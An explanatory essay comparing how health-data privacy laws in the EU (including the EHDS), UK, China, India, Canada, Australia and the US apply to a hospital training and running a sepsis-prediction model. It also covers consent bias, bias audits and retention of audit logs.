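The EU is building a common route for secondary use of health data, the European Health Data Space (EHDS). Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025) lists training and testing the AI in medical devices among its purposes. A developer will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. If the body agrees, hospitals and other data holders must supply the data, and the developer can work on them inside a secure computer system. The developer can take out only anonymous results, so whether it can take out a trained model will depend on whether the model has memorised anyone's records.

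Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that choice later. An opt-out doesn't affect permits already issued or the use of records for the patient's own care, and countries may override it for certain important public purposes.

The regulation came into force in March 2025 but applies in stages, which run until 2035, according to Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force*. The dates below come mainly from the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*.

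| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to adopt several sets of detailed rules |
| March 2029 | Secondary use begins for most data, including electronic health records |
| March 2031 | Secondary use extends to further categories, such as genomic data |

A hospital that wants to train its sepsis model in December 2026 therefore can't use the EHDS route, and its patients can't yet use the opt-out. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), the regulation "specifies and complements" patients' rights under the GDPR, so the GDPR will still apply. Hospitals and companies will also remain free to make their own agreements outside the EHDS, so opting out will block only one route to commercial use of a patient's record, though she might reasonably think it blocks them all.

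### The United Kingdom

The UK's version of the GDPR gives the hospital similar grounds for care and research. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes clear that commercial research can count as scientific, which helps the developer. The duty of confidence also applies, so the hospital would rely on implied consent to run the model on Mr Hale. To let outside researchers train on identifiable records, it would need patients' consent or, in England and Wales, approval under section 251. A project with that approval would normally exclude the records of patients in England who have used the national opt-out.

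The UK can send data freely to the EU, and the EU has renewed its approval of transfers to the UK until 2031. The UK has joined the Data Privacy Framework, which covers transfers to the United States, through an extension. For other countries, the test since 2026 has been whether protection would be "materially lower" than in the UK. This may be easier to satisfy than the EU's test, but that will not be clear until courts or regulators apply it.

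### China and India

China's Personal Information Protection Law classes medical data as sensitive. Hospitals may use it only for a specific purpose and when strictly needed, and if they rely on consent, that consent must be separate from consent to anything else. The law allows some uses without consent, for example to protect someone's life in an emergency, but it has no general exception for research. The hospital would therefore probably have to get consent from its 200,000 past patients or anonymise their records before training the model. Patients who consent can later withdraw their consent.

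Using a foreign cloud is the hardest step in China. Health ministry rules from 2014 bar hospitals from storing patients' health information on servers abroad. Under general rules from 2024, an organisation that sends sensitive data on 10,000 or more people abroad in a year also needs a government security assessment. China and the United States set almost the same threshold for health data, partly because each government worries about how the other would use the data.

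India's main privacy statute is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) discusses the Act's two main grounds for processing personal data, consent and a list of "legitimate uses". The list includes medical emergencies, which could cover a sepsis alert. Unlike the GDPR, the Act has no stricter category for health data.

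The Act exempts research that follows official standards and isn't used to make decisions about particular people. Training the sepsis model on past patients' records might qualify, but running it on Mr Hale wouldn't. The Act allows data transfers abroad unless the government restricts them, and the government can require large data users to keep certain data in India.

Most of these duties don't apply until May 2027, under rules the government published in November 2025. Until then, Indian companies, including private hospital chains, remain under 2011 rules that require written consent to collect medical records.

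### Canada and Australia

Canada may replace its federal privacy law for businesses, which dates from 2000. The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The bill includes rights concerning automated decisions and fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue. In *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, Gittens, Promislow and colleagues (2026) expect it to affect consent, AI and data transfers. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill was still before Parliament in September. The law professor Michael Geist estimates that it won't take effect until about 2030, according to *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026). The bill would probably matter more to the developer than to the hospital, because provincial law governs most hospital records.

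Australia passed a more modest rule in 2024 that takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by its federal Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions software makes or substantially helps to make, and what personal information it uses. Mr Hale could then learn from the hospital's policy that it uses such software, but the rule gives him no right to refuse it.

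### The sepsis project in five places

The table leaves out many exceptions, and the entries for India describe the rules due in May 2027.

| Place | Train on past records | Use a cloud abroad | Run on new patients | Let the developer reuse results | Patient's right to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Without consent, as operations or as research with a waiver | Yes, except under some state laws and national security limits | Without consent, as treatment | If authorised by patients, or de-identified under the contract | May ask, but the hospital can usually refuse |
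| EU | Without consent where research law allows | Yes, to approved countries or with safeguards | Without consent, as care | With explicit consent, under research law or, from 2029, with a permit | Can object for personal reasons, and opt out of the EHDS from 2029 |
| UK | With consent or special approval if outsiders see identifiable records | Yes, to approved countries or with safeguards | With implied consent | With consent or special approval, unless anonymous | National opt-out in England |
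| China | Usually with separate consent | Generally not | With consent, or without it in an emergency | With separate consent, unless anonymous | Can refuse or withdraw consent |
| India | Possibly without consent, as research | Yes, unless the government restricts it | With consent, or without it in an emergency | With consent, or possibly as research | Can withdraw consent |

The United States gives hospitals the most freedom over the first step and patients the least say. China's written rules do nearly the opposite. But a right to refuse gives patients little control if they sign whatever the hospital hands them on admission, so the table is a better guide to what hospitals must do than to how much control patients have.

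### Whether consent rules distort the data

Developers and researchers often complain that privacy law makes care less safe because it deprives them of the records they need to build and check software. The best evidence for this concerns laws that require every patient's consent. *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu et al., 2004) describes a registry that had to ask stroke patients or their families for permission, and enrolled only 39% of patients in its first phase and 51% in its second. About 7% of the enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with 22% of the others, because staff often couldn't ask those who died early or were very ill. A model trained on the registry would have underestimated deaths by about half.

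The same would probably happen to a sepsis model, because the patients who matter most are the least able to sign a form. Researchers also can't easily correct for the missing patients. Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies that asked for consent to use medical records and found that patients who agreed differed from those who didn't, but with no consistent direction or size.

This is a strong argument against requiring individual consent for training, but a much weaker one against an opt-out. A few refusals hardly matter, but many from one group would, as in the earlier example of patients with HIV. A hospital could check for this by comparing opt-out numbers by age, sex and district, without using anyone's medical details.

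Limits on transferring data abroad have also delayed research. In *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), three federations of European academies reported that the GDPR's rules had affected more than 5,000 joint projects with the US National Institutes of Health. American public bodies often can't sign the standard contract clauses because doing so could make them answerable to foreign courts. The report doesn't show how many patients were worse off as a result, but the delays are hard to defend when the partner is a public research institute with good security.

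Other projects suggest that good design can avoid much of the conflict. Early in the pandemic, Williamson and colleagues (2020) used the OpenSAFELY system to study Covid-19 deaths among 17 million adults in England. They sent their code to the computers that already held the records, received only summary results, and published within months. The project shows that strong security needn't slow research down, but because an emergency order had set aside the usual duty of confidence, it doesn't show that the work would have been as quick under ordinary law.

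### Sensitive data and checks for bias

A hospital can't tell whether its model fails Black patients more often unless it knows which patients are Black. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared readings from pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, with blood tests. When the oximeter showed a seemingly safe level, the blood test showed dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. The researchers could find this only because the records included race. French hospitals generally don't record ethnicity, so they would struggle to repeat the study. Sepsis software also commonly uses oxygen readings, so the same error could affect its results.

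Opt-outs make such checks less precise. Suppose 2% of the hospital's 200,000 past patients had sepsis, and a particular minority makes up 1.5% of patients. The minority would then have about 60 sepsis cases. If the model catches 48 of them, its true detection rate for the group could plausibly be between 68% and 88%. If 40% of the group opt out, only 36 cases remain, and the range widens to about 65% to 90%. The hospital might miss a real difference between groups. These patients could benefit most from the check, and the hospital should tell them so when it explains the opt-out.

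The EU has tried to resolve the problem in Article 10(5) of the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the article lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass them on, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

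The allowance is sensible, but it fits a one-off check better than continuing oversight. A model can become biased after launch, and by then the developer may have deleted the data needed to detect the bias. The original text also covers only developers, not the hospitals that use their systems. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed extending the allowance to users, so a hospital needs to check the amended Act that became law in July 2026. The hospital may also have grounds under the GDPR, which allows the use of health data to ensure the quality and safety of care where EU or national law provides for it.

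### Records and logs for reviewers

Privacy law rarely prevents a doctor from seeing the record she needs to check an alert. HHS explains that HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule, which limits how much information is shared, doesn't apply when a provider requests information for treatment. The GDPR requires data to be "adequate" for its purpose as well as limited to what is necessary, and a sepsis alert without Mr Hale's surgical notes is arguably inadequate. If the doctor can't see those notes, it is more likely because two computer systems don't connect or a manager has read the law too cautiously.

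Audits create a more serious conflict, because auditors need a log of what the software received, what it produced and what the doctor did. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, while the GDPR forbids them to keep personal data longer than necessary. Six months is enough for sepsis, since doctors usually know within days whether a patient had it, but too short for X-rays that software files as normal, because a missed cancer may not appear for a year or two. The hospital may keep those logs longer if it can justify doing so, and it should set the retention period before the software goes live.

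The developer also has a good safety reason to want results, because a fault at one hospital may affect all the developer's customers. The hospital can often meet this need with totals, such as 500 alerts in a month, of which 60 were right. Totals can show that something is wrong but not why. Somebody has to look at individual cases to find out, for example, that the alert misfires after lung surgery. The hospital's own staff could do this and send the developer their findings, if they have the skill and time.

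Weaker privacy could also make care less safe. Agaku and colleagues (2014) found in a national survey that about 12% of American adults had withheld information from a healthcare provider because they worried about privacy or security. Surveys can't show how many of them were harmed as a result. If Mrs Dunn had expected her doctor to pass on what she said about her drinking, she might have kept quiet, and neither he nor a prescribing program would have known to avoid drugs that are dangerous with alcohol.
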